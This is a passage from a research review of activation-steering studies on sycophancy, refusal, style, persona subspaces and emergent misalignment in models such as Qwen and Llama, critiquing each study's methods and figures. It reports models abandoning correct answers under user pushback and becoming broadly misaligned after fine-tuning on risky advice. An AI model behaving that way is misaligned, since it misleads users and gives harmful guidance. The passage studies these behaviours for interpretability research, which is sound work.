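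Models abandon their answers more readily on some questions than on others, so a plain difference of means might separate hard questions from easy ones. The analysis therefore used only questions on which the same model gave way to some kinds of pushback and held firm against others. It took the difference between the activations in these two cases for each question, then averaged the differences across questions.

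They scored each direction by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of giving way above a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored each question's cases with a direction estimated from the other questions. A direction counted as usable only if it reached 0.70, a threshold they set before collecting any data, and beat directions estimated from shuffled labels.

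| Model | Gave way | Matched questions | Score | Change in giving way after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 17 | 0.678 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 61 | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 66 | 0.617 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 75 | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 61 | 0.720 | not tested |
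| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 84 | 0.569 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 84 | 0.655 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 84 | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

No model below 7 billion parameters reached the threshold, in line with the pair's earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), but all three larger models did. The score did not keep rising with size, though the 14B model may have scored lower only because it rarely gave way, which left fewer examples to learn from. The Llama models are not independent evidence about size, because Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning the 8B model.

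Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the method failed in small models because the signal is absent, since the same method detected whether a prompt contained any pushback with a perfect score in all eight models. But pushback is much easier to detect because it adds text to the prompt, so this result does not show that the method would find a faint signal. In all but the smallest model, the method also scored higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so some information about giving way was readable in both families well below 7B.

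Removing the direction from Qwen 7B reduced the rate of giving way on new questions from 17.8% to 13.0%, because the model kept its answer more often rather than dodging the question. But about three quarters of the behaviour remained, so this direction is at most one contributor. The study also did not test removing a random direction from the same model. Its control was the failed direction in the 1.5B model, where the interval is wide enough to include the same 4.8-point fall.

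Llama 8B gives a clearer null result, because its interval excludes a fall that large. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction can carry information about a behaviour without the model using it to produce that behaviour. At a score of 0.710, the direction still ranks 29% of pairs wrongly, and the score could reflect something that merely accompanies giving in.

An imprecise estimate of the direction would produce the same result. Suppose Llama has a compliance direction, and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it. If the rest of the activation has no component along the estimated direction, removing that direction reduces the component along the real one by only $0.3^2$, or 9%. Llama's pass is also doubtful, because it cleared the threshold by only 0.01 and its reported score is slightly too high, having been taken from the best of 32 layers.

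The direction could also partly reflect how the user objected. Each question had only one reply per kind of pushback, so every comparison between giving way and holding firm also compared two kinds of pushback. To check this, Aamir and Bin Adil estimated a separate direction for each kind. All the cosines between these directions were positive, which suggests a common element, but in the three models that passed they ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. Some of that spread may be noise, because the lowest cosines in Qwen 7B involved a condition with only 11 cases of giving way.

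Qwen 7B gave in more often to simple doubt than to distress, while Llama 8B did the opposite. Giving in can also correct a wrong answer. In the smallest Qwen model, pushback made correct answers wrong at 5.0 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. This ratio fell steadily to 0.7 at 14B, and in Llama it fell from 3.6 to 1.0. Qwen's direction scores instead jumped between 3B and 7B, so the two trends probably have different causes.

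As with Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy directions, a direction that makes the model give way less often may simply make it less agreeable. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that its sycophancy direction represented agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, the model was sycophantic only 5% of the time, yet steering against the direction reduced its agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30%. Vennemeyer and colleagues guard against confusing sycophancy with general agreement by counting agreement with false claims separately from agreement with true ones.

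### Is there a shared compliance subspace?

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) proposes that sycophancy and conformity both come from one "compliance subspace". It defines sycophancy as yielding to one authoritative user, and conformity as yielding to a group of other agents. Across 15 models, those that yielded more to a user also tended to yield more to a group, but one rate explained only 31% of the variance in the other.

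The evidence for the subspace comes from two-dimensional PCA plots of three models' activations. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds of pressure shifted the activations in similar directions relative to neutral prompts. Zhang and Chen infer a high cosine similarity from the acute angles in these plots, but their results include no cosine values.

A two-dimensional plot can't establish that user pressure and group pressure shift activations in a shared direction. Suppose user pressure shifts the average activation by $(2,1,5,0)$ and group pressure shifts it by $(2,1,0,5)$. If the questions differ enough along the first two coordinates, PCA keeps only those, and the two shifts look identical. In the full space, their cosine is 5/30, or 0.17, and the angle between them is about 80°. The plots are also inconsistent with one another. In InternLM3-8B, user pressure moved the activations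 mainly along the first component and group pressure mainly along the second. Zhang and Chen count this as support because the angle is still acute, but two nearly perpendicular shifts can also form an acute angle.

The plots also group activations by prompt, not by what the model did. Both kinds of pressure add a wrong answer to the prompt, so a similar shift could reflect only that answer's presence. Aamir and Bin Adil's results make this a serious possibility, because the presence of pushback was perfectly readable even in models with no usable direction for giving in to it. A fairer test would compare prompts that apply the same pressure but lead to different answers, then measure the cosine in the full space.

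Zhang and Chen also report that compliance follows from a competition between a social signal, $S$, and an information signal, $I$. With $L$ for the score the model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities, they define

$$S=L(\text{false}\mid\text{pressure})-L(\text{false}\mid\text{neutral})$$

$$I=L(\text{true}\mid\text{neutral})-L(\text{false}\mid\text{neutral})$$

A straight line in these two quantities separated compliance from resistance with 73–90% accuracy. But subtracting gives

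$$S-I=L(\text{false}\mid\text{pressure})-L(\text{true}\mid\text{neutral})$$

$S>I$ means the false answer scores higher under pressure than the true answer did without pressure. This is close to a definition of giving way, so its predictive success is weak evidence for a particular mechanism.

### Opposite behaviour, similar emotions

A model that gives in easily to pushback might also represent emotions such as anxiety differently from one that doesn't. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted directions for 21 emotions from 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared how the emotions were arranged in each. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B showed opposite patterns of compliance. Over five rounds of pushback, Qwen gave up its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two, but Llama followed format instructions better, scoring 0.85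 to Qwen's 0.61. These tests involved no harmful requests, so they do not measure refusal.

The rank correlation between the two models' emotion arrangements was 0.81, close to the average of 0.83 for all pairs of instruction-tuned models outside the Gemma family. Jeong concludes that the differences in compliance arise downstream of the emotion representation. The comparison covers one pair of models, and the contrast in behaviour may depend on the test. In Aamir and Bin Adil's test, which used a single round of pushback, the same Llama model gave way more often than the same Qwen model (44.2% versus 31.0%). Two models with similar emotion arrangements can also connect emotions to their decisions differently, or have separate compliance directions that an emotion comparison would not reveal.

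### Do refusal and sycophancy change together?

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. After they disrupted the model's refusal signal, restoring the activation's score along one direction recovered 94.2% of what was lost. For sycophancy, they compared runs where the model was told to be sycophantic with runs where it was told not to be. The score along the sycophancy direction accounted for 29.7% of the resulting shift in the model's preferred answers, and the rest of the activation at that layer accounted for 48.5%. Steering along the sycophancy direction still cut the model's sycophancy rating from 80 to 39, so a direction can be effective for steering even if it doesn't account for most of the behaviour.

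The gap between 94.2% and 29.7% probably exaggerates how much simpler refusal is. The researchers chose which parts of the model to disrupt by their effect on the refusal direction, so restoring that direction was likely to undo the damage. The sycophancy test used a difference between instructions, which can affect the model in many other ways.

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether changing one behaviour changes another. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy direction to the activations. The added direction supplied some of the sycophancy during training, so fine-tuning had to build less of it into the weights. Once the direction was removed after training, the models were less sycophantic than models fine-tuned on the same answers without it.

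Refusal changed much less than sycophancy. In the largest model (35B), sycophancy was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, but refusal of 296 harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the 2B model, sycophancy was 43 points lower and refusal was also 7.1 points lower. Training with the direction reversed made all three models more sycophantic but hardly changed their refusals. One seventh of the examples that defined the direction involved harmful requests, which should have tied it more closely to refusal.

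The results were different when the same requests ended with praise, trust or disappointment and urged the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had reduced refusal of these requests by 8–28 points compared with the base models. Selected versions trained with the added direction recovered more than half of that loss in the 9B model and about 95% in the largest model. The real benefit may be smaller, because Wang and colleagues chose these versions from several and revised some training settings during the experiments.

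Compliance therefore behaves like two things: carrying out requests and giving way to the user. A model can become much less sycophantic while refusing about as often, and the two behaviours seem to interact mainly when a user pushes back on a refusal. It is still unclear whether they are also geometrically distinct, because none of these studies reports how much their subspaces overlap in the same model.

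## Is style separate from persona?

Nadaf measured how much a style subspace and a persona subspace overlap in the same model, the comparison missing from the studies of refusal and sycophancy. The result depends on how style is distinguished from persona, which varies between papers. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, count answering in Chinese as a style, while *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) counts it as a persona.

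Pessimism is even harder to classify. Xu and Sheng's pessimistic system prompt tells the model to treat all effort as futile and human existence as meaningless. A model that follows it changes its opinions as well as its wording, so a direction found with this prompt may represent both.

### Editing a style with one direction

Xu and Sheng gave chat models 10,000 harmless instructions, each with and without a system prompt requesting a style, and took the difference of means at each layer. GPT-4 then chose the layer whose direction, $\hat r$, produced the style best. They built this direction into the weights by changing the matrices that write to the residual stream:

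$$W'=W+\alpha\,\hat r\hat r^\top W$$

The change multiplies whatever a matrix writes along $\hat r$ by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\alpha=1.2$, a layer that added 3 along the poetic direction now adds 6.6, and one that added −3 now adds −6.6, so the edit can only amplify what the model already writes.

Xu and Sheng tested eight styles in Llama-3-8B: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the edited models' replies showed the intended style, compared with 99% when a system prompt requested it. The edited models also scored lower on quality, with 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.62. These figures contradict the paper's statement that the edit matches prompting on quality and produces the style more consistently.

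Adding two style directions together produced the requested mixture in 95% of replies for pessimistic and poetic, and in 92% for emoji and poetic, as judged by GPT-4. Prompting for a mixed style achieved 75%. The test shows that two style directions can work at once, but not that they are independent. GPT-4 gave each reply a single yes or no and was told to answer no only if the style was clearly missing, so one style could have weakened the other without affecting the score. A test of independence would add only the poetic direction and measure whether the replies became more or less pessimistic.

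Style editing had little effect on refusal. The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply rose from 5% to 7% in Llama-3-8B and from 2% to 4% in Llama-2-7B. But when an edited model refused, it often gave a short stock apology with no trace of the new style. Xu and Sheng suggest that the refusal direction is strong enough to overwhelm the style direction. A simpler possibility is that a one-sentence apology is too short to show much poetic style.

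Not every style responds to a single direction. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared many stylistic traits in two models. In both, steering worked well for formal tone, bullet points and step-by-step answers, but poorly for rhyme, screenplays and the third person. It tended to work best for traits close to the models' usual output. Xu and Sheng also failed to make a model a convincing botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, because the edited model was inconsistent and lacked the expertise it showed when prompted.

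### Keeping content out of a style subspace

A style may need several directions. In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed DRESS, a method that edits a whole style subspace. They had GPT-4 rewrite lines from Shakespeare's plays in modern English with the same meaning, and did the same for *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel. They added ordinary questions with answers in both the old and the modern style.

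DRESS then trains a probe on each attention head of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and keeps the heads that best distinguish the two styles. Within each of these heads, it applies SVD to the differences between paired activations and keeps the leading directions to form the subspace. During generation, DRESS adjusts the steering strength at every token based on how far the activation is from the average for the target style.

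Ma and colleagues rated replies by multiplying scores for style, similarity in meaning to the unedited reply, and fluency. For the Chinese novel, DRESS scored 29.1%, compared with 21.8% for an earlier method that uses one direction per head. Most of the gain came from adjusting the strength, since DRESS with a fixed strength scored 23.8%. Similarity in meaning was nearly the same, at 70.3% for the earlier method and 70.8% for DRESS. Restricting the edit to a style subspace therefore did little to preserve meaning in this test.

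Ma and colleagues assume that style and meaning are orthogonal because directions in a very large space usually are. But this is true of unrelated directions, and style and meaning may be related. As a check, they plotted the activations of one head, and the two styles separated along the first two directions of the style subspace but overlapped along two directions outside it. This is evidence that the subspace contains style, but it doesn't show whether the subspace also contains meaning.

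A style direction computed from two sets of texts can also include content if the sets differ in subject. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, avoid this by running each text through the model with and without a LoRA adapter trained on one style, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. They use PCA to keep only the eight directions along which these differences vary most. When they skipped the PCA step in Qwen2.5-7B, answers steered towards simplicity were about as simple, but their rating for scientific accuracy fell from 6.85 to 5.20. The discarded components apparently affected content more than style.

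The adapter can also learn content. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) addresses this problem in adapters trained on one author's writing. It has a language model rewrite the author's passages as plain statements, trains a second adapter on those statements, and uses the second adapter's main input directions to identify content to remove from the first. If an author's style and subjects share directions, removing the content will also remove some of the style.

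### Finding styles by sampling

All these methods need someone to choose the style in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, instead let a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness. They averaged the activations over each reply's tokens in the second-to-last layer, applied PCA to the 30 averages and kept two components. To name a component, they steered the model in both directions along it and asked a Llama-3 model to describe the stylistic difference in one word.

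Eight people separately listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components' labels matched something people had asked for. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, 35.3% did, about the same as the 38.4% from applying PCA to text embeddings, which doesn't use the model's activations.

The 72.8% figure is generous. People listed 3.9 controls each on average, so every label had about 31 chances to match, and a common word such as "formality" would often match. The labelling prompt also required a style word even if the component mainly reflected length. Mallavarapu and Gu give a breakdown for only one run, in which 62.5% of labels matched under the usual rule and 25% matched a person's wording exactly.

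The leading components can be structural because PCA ranks directions by variance, which is also why topic hid warmth in the first section's example. Bullet points affect tokens throughout a reply, while a warmer tone may change only a few phrases. The first two components can therefore capture format and length but not warmth.

If all the bulleted replies are also curt, PCA can't separate format from tone, because the two vary together and a single component represents both. Mallavarapu and Gu describe the DeepSeek result as this kind of entanglement between structure and style. They also recognise that style may lie in later components, which they did not examine. In that case, style would be separate from format but account for less of the variance.

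### The same words from a different speaker

To compare style with a behaviour, Nadaf used a technique called contrastive teacher forcing on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Teacher forcing means giving a model fixed text to read instead of letting it write its own. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as giving reckless, harmful guidance, and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as cautious and helpful. The difference is

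$$\delta=\bar h(\text{answer}\mid\text{reckless speaker})-\bar h(\text{answer}\mid\text{cautious speaker})$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over the answer's tokens. Both readings contain exactly the same answer, so $\delta$ can't come from what the answer says or how it says it. It reflects only the description of the speaker. The description may affect the activations without affecting what the model would do, which is why the method needs separate causal tests.

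Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), using a differently worded pair of descriptions for each question. With 24 layers per question, this gave 288 differences per domain. The four leading singular directions of these differences span that domain's persona subspace. Nadaf built style subspaces in the same way from 12 contrasts, such as formal versus casual and terse versus florid, and topic subspaces from 12 contrasts in subject.

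This study gives the model the same neutral answer after describing the speaker as formal or casual. Its style subspace therefore represents the style implied by the description, whereas DRESS compares texts that differ in style. A subspace built from formal and casual texts might overlap with persona more or less than this one does.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Typical angle between domains | Overlap with persona |
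|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 25° | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° | 0.097 |

The overlap expected by chance between domains is 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, so the persona subspaces are far more alike than random ones. The style subspaces are even more alike, because formal and casual speech differ in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. Reckless advice varies more between subjects, because recklessness with a drug dose has little in common with recklessness in a computer program. Overlap between domains measures how consistent a contrast is, so the higher overlap for style doesn't show whether persona is separate from it.

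### Distinct but not orthogonal

Nadaf merged the four domains' subspaces into one rank-8 subspace for persona and another for style. Their overlap is 0.182, which means 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. This overlap is still far above the chance value of 0.0016, so the two subspaces are distinct but not orthogonal.

An overlap of 0.182 is also large enough to matter in practice. A unit step in a random direction within the persona subspace has a component in the style subspace with an average squared length of 0.182, or a length of about 0.43. Steering persona by 10 units would typically shift the style part of the activation by about 4.

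The overlap is concentrated in a few directions. The eight squared cosines between the subspaces add up to $8\times0.182=1.46$, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable. A single direction can't account for this total, because no squared cosine can exceed 1. If two directions account for nearly all of it, their typical cosine is about 0.85, or an angle of about 31°. The persona subspace would then contain two directions close to the style subspace and six almost entirely outside it.

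The 82% figure weights all eight directions equally, but Nadaf's results imply that the leading direction in each domain accounts for 43–50% of the squared size of the persona differences. If that direction is one of the two closest to style, persona is much more stylistic than the 82% figure suggests. The study does not report which directions the subspaces share.

Some of the overlap between persona and style may have nothing to do with style. Persona also overlaps with topic about 60 times more than chance predicts. Any change to the system prompt may shift activations along some of the same directions, and directions with high variance can raise all the overlaps. Persona's overlap with style is about twice its overlap with topic, so comparing it only with random subspaces exaggerates how specific the connection is to style.

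As a further check, Nadaf shuffled which of the eight domain subspaces counted as persona and which as style. Of the 70 possible groupings, the true one gave almost the lowest overlap. This shows that the two sets of subspaces are not interchangeable, although different persona or style descriptions could still change the overlap.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also argues that persona directions represent behaviour rather than surface style. It extracted directions for opposing traits, such as hostile and patient, separately and found that steering with them had roughly opposite effects. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern, but a change of tone could, because hostile and patient replies also sound different. A direction for a compliant persona had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, compared with about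 0.01 or less for a random direction, which is a better sign of a link to behaviour.

### Removing and adding the persona subspace

Nadaf used emergent misalignment to test whether the persona subspace affects behaviour. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned replies to 27.7% of unrelated questions, as judged by a larger Qwen model. When Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning while projecting a rank-4 persona subspace out of the activations at each of three layers, none of the 2,100 replies was misaligned. When random subspaces of the same rank were projected out instead, the rate was 27.5%.

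The projection also removed the behaviour the training was meant to teach. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model give risky financial advice in 90% of the relevant replies, and adding the projection reduced this to zero. Nadaf had set a maximum acceptable loss of five percentage points. The two results are not independent, because the judge used the same alignment rating for both. Anything that raises alignment everywhere must also make the financial advice look less risky.

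The projection may have removed the model's disposition to behave badly or its ability to represent a bad character. Alternatively, the model may have learned to give risky advice, but in a form that works only while the projection is on. Nadaf turned the projection off before testing, which restored the model's usual activations along the persona directions. Testing with the projection still on could help distinguish these explanations.

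The random control is also weak. A random rank-4 subspace contains about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona subspace contains much more. A better control would project out a subspace that contains as much as the persona subspace does. The style subspace would be an obvious choice, but Nadaf did not try it. We therefore can't tell whether misalignment depends on the part of the persona subspace inside the style subspace or the part outside it.

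Nadaf ran a similar check for the Assistant Axis, the direction that marks a model's default character. The average cosine between the persona subspace and this axis was 0.565. When Nadaf removed the shared part from the persona subspace and projected out the rest, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%, so the effect doesn't depend on that overlap.

Adding the leading persona direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misalignment. When the added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation, 5.6% of replies were misaligned, and at 30%, 45.4% were. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. At 50%, fewer than one reply in 20 was coherent.

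Projecting the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned worked less well, reducing misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%. The persona subspace seems to matter more while misalignment is forming than afterwards, though the projection may just be less effective by then.

Separately trained models also seem to use much the same directions. The activation shifts in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. This fits the idea that the models learned a general character and not just three kinds of bad advice.

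Evidence from the start of training is weaker. Nadaf compared insecure code with nearly identical code presented as teaching material. The first training step on the insecure code increased the model's preference for misaligned answers about 7% more than the first step on the teaching version. But a step on ordinary chat data increased it even more, and by the end of training, models given the teaching version gave slightly more misaligned replies than those given the insecure code.

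### Why the weight edits failed

Blocking the same subspace in the weight gradients had almost no effect on misalignment. Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and, at each step, removed the part of the gradient that would have changed their output along the persona directions. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it, and the model learned to give risky advice about equally often in both cases. Training on only the removed part of the gradient gave a rate of 11.5%, so changes along the persona directions can cause misalignment but aren't necessary for it.

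This is consistent with the activation result. Suppose a later layer turns any signal along a direction $x$ into a signal along the persona direction $u$. Training can then raise the score along $u$ by writing along $x$, and a filter that blocks only writing along $u$ has no effect. Projecting $u$ out of the activations still removes the signal, whatever its source.

Editing the weights after training was no more successful. In the three published models trained on bad advice, only 0.3% of the weight update wrote along the persona subspace, and subtracting that part did not selectively reduce misalignment. Nadaf also tried to remove the original model's disposition to behave badly while keeping its ability to portray a bad character on request, but the edit reduced that ability at least as much as the disposition.

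Nadaf also projected the persona subspace out of some of the original model's output matrices and then added the persona direction to its activations. The preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same steering strength as in the unedited model, but rose 21% faster. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the directions the edit cleared. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

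But the edit covered only six of the model's 96 output matrices, so the others could still write along the persona directions. Adding the direction to the activations bypasses the edited matrices, so the experiment shows that later layers still respond to the persona direction, a response the edit did not try to change. All three edits were tested only on the probability the model assigned to fixed answers, not on the text it generated.

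Nadaf used the weights to find eight directions along which the three published models had changed most, then prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing along them. This reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but reduced the rate of misaligned replies only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's score for portraying a bad character on request also fell, from 9.3 to 3.5, which makes it more plausible that preventing misalignment also removes some of the model's ability to represent bad characters.

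### Do other models behave the same way?

Nadaf worked alone and tested one model at one size, trained only with LoRA. The persona subspace also comes from a post-trained model, so it is unclear whether pretraining or post-training created it.

The closest outside check is *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which found a persona direction that affects misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. LoRA training on insecure code moved the model along this direction and made 3.4% of its replies misaligned, while training all the weights on the same data moved it the opposite way, and only 0.3% were misaligned. According to Nadaf, projecting a persona direction out during one LoRA run reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% while the model kept its coding skill. Preventing misalignment may therefore not always mean losing what the training was meant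 to teach.

Steering away from the direction had the opposite effect to projecting it out. When Drake and Eberstadt steered away from it while training all the weights on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model.

Compensation during training could explain the difference. Suppose a persona score of 2 fits the training data best, and steering subtracts 5 throughout training. The weights must then learn to produce a score of 7, and the score stays at 7 when the steering stops. Projection sets the score to zero whatever the weights produce, so compensating along that direction would not improve the fit. The same reasoning fits Wang, Zou and Wu's finding that training with a reversed sycophancy direction made models more sycophantic.

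## Can one trait be changed without changing others?

Nadaf's persona subspace represents a whole character. Developers may want finer control, for example to make a model more outgoing without making it careless. The experiments in this section test whether traits can change independently, and most also measure whether the traits' directions are geometrically distinct.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for turning a short description of a trait into a direction, which they call a persona vector. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions meant to bring out the trait, and a guide for scoring the trait from 0 to 100. The model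 under study then answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the mean activation over replies that show the trait minus the mean activation over replies that don't.

The other 20 questions test the vector. Adding the "outgoing" vector raised the model's outgoing score from 45 to 85, adding it twice raised the score to 98, and subtracting it lowered the score to 23. Researchers can also monitor a model by tracking how far its activations move along a persona vector during a conversation.

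The two sets of replies used to compute a persona vector differ in wording, unlike the two readings in Nadaf's method, so the vector can also pick up style or a second trait, such as talkativeness in the careless replies.

Some traits are a poor test of side effects because the model already shows them strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured 53 traits in two models. All nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than ten points with it. If steering for another trait doesn't raise a score that is already near its maximum, that isn't evidence that the two traits are independent.

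### The Big Five

Psychologists often describe human personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, extracted a direction for each from conversations labelled high or low in that trait. They took the difference of means at each layer and combined the layers into one direction, giving more weight to those that separated high from low best. The cosines between the directions were:

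| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 0.04 | | |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.25 | |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.55 |

Only conscientiousness and extraversion are close to orthogonal. Moving an activation 10 units along the extraversion direction raises its openness score by 6.8 at that layer.

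Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, makes all ten pairwise cosines positive. One direction then accounts for about 52% of the squared length of the five unit vectors, compared with 20% if they were orthogonal. This suggests that the individual traits are variations on a general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant characters.

Two traits may appear linked partly because a dataset has few examples that show one without the other, such as warm replies that don't flatter. Suppose 90% of the warm replies are also flattering, but only 10% of the curt ones are. If warmth and flattery lie on perpendicular axes, the difference of means between warm and curt replies is $(1,0.8)$, which has a cosine of 0.62 with flattery. If both groups had the same share of flattering replies, the difference would be $(1,0)$.

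Training on balanced examples may not be enough to change one behaviour without changing others. Ibrahim and colleagues made replies warmer without changing their content, but the models they trained on those replies still became less accurate.

### Making the directions orthogonal

Bhandari and colleagues (2025) report that removing the overlap by making all five directions orthogonal substantially weakened the effect of steering, though they give no figure. They therefore separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

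Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this more systematically in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. One of their methods finds the perpendicular directions closest to the original ones. If two directions have a cosine of 0.68, they are 47° apart, and the method turns each outwards by 21.5°, giving it a cosine of 0.93 with its original. For the five traits in Llama, these cosines were between 0.83 and 0.94, so the new directions were still close to the originals.

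A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the absolute difference between Llama's scores when steered up and when steered down, so the largest possible value is 4.

| Steered trait | Change in that trait, original → orthogonal | Largest change in another trait, original → orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.6 |
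| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.1 |

Steering stayed just as strong, unlike in the 2025 paper, but the side effects hardly shrank. On average, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. As with Sharma and colleagues' refusal categories, the effects were uneven. Steering conscientiousness up along its orthogonal direction lowered extraversion by 1.1 points in Llama, but steering extraversion lowered conscientiousness by only 0.4.

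Bhandari and colleagues conclude that traits can remain linked even when their directions are orthogonal. Later layers could link them, but much of the effect could also come from the scoring. The scoring guide in the 2025 paper, whose evaluation the 2026 study follows, lists "positive affect" as a sign of extraversion and "negative affect" as a sign of neuroticism. Making a reply more cheerful will therefore raise its extraversion score and lower its neuroticism score. In the 2025 paper, a model steered towards low conscientiousness wrote "I hate writing essays! They're stupid!", which a judge could also reasonably call disagreeable and neurotic.

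The steering was also strong enough to move most traits through three quarters of the scale. At that strength, a small side effect could grow as large as the intended change. The study doesn't report results for weaker steering, which might separate the traits better, or for random vectors of the same length, which would show how much any strong disturbance changes the scores.

Another method seemed to destroy the meaning of some traits. It subtracts each direction's overlap with the earlier ones, so the result depends on their order. Steering Llama towards extraversion with the new directions lowered extraversion by 3.1 points and raised neuroticism by 2.9. This is nearly the opposite of the normal result, which suggests that the calculation reversed the vector's sign. Software for such calculations often reverses signs, and multiplying the vector by −1 would correct it.

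The study also reports that orthogonal directions made the replies less fluent. For high extraversion, the fluency score was 3.8, compared with 4.9 in the 2025 paper. But in the fluency prompt printed in the 2025 paper, the judge is told to rate the personality trait, so these scores may not measure fluency.

### Smaller side effects in PERSONA

Feng and colleagues report small, predictable side effects and describe their persona vectors as approximately orthogonal, but their own figures don't fit that description. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". These overlaps are as large as the strongest in the Big Five table, so the two groups differ mainly in how they describe the geometry.

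The side effects were nevertheless small in the pairs Feng and colleagues tested. When they added the "nervous" vector twice, the model's nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8, while its carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 18.2, an increase 18% as large.

A cosine can overestimate a side effect as well as underestimate it, and here it would suggest a larger increase than the one measured. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.60, so if they are about equally long, adding the nervous vector twice moves the activation along the careless direction by 1.2 times the length of the careless vector. Adding the careless vector only once raised carelessness to 83.8. The rest of the nervous vector may counteract its careless part, or later layers may respond differently to the combination.

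In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the strength of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose by 13.1 points and extraversion by 1.9, or 15% as much. In Bhandari and colleagues' Llama results, steering agreeableness changed extraversion 67% as much as it changed agreeableness, even when the directions were orthogonal.

Several differences between the studies could explain this gap:

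- Feng and colleagues used the outgoing vector throughout, so extraversion was already about 84 out of 100 and had little room to rise.
- Their vectors come from one model's own replies to contrasting instructions, whereas the Big Five directions come from an existing dataset, in which traits may occur together.
- Bhandari and colleagues compared strong steering in opposite directions, which makes all the differences larger.
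- Feng and colleagues tested side effects in only a few pairs, while the other study measured all 20 combinations of a steered trait and another trait.

The choice of model is less likely to explain the overlap itself, because in the 2025 paper one component accounted for 50–56% of the variation among the five directions in each of four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

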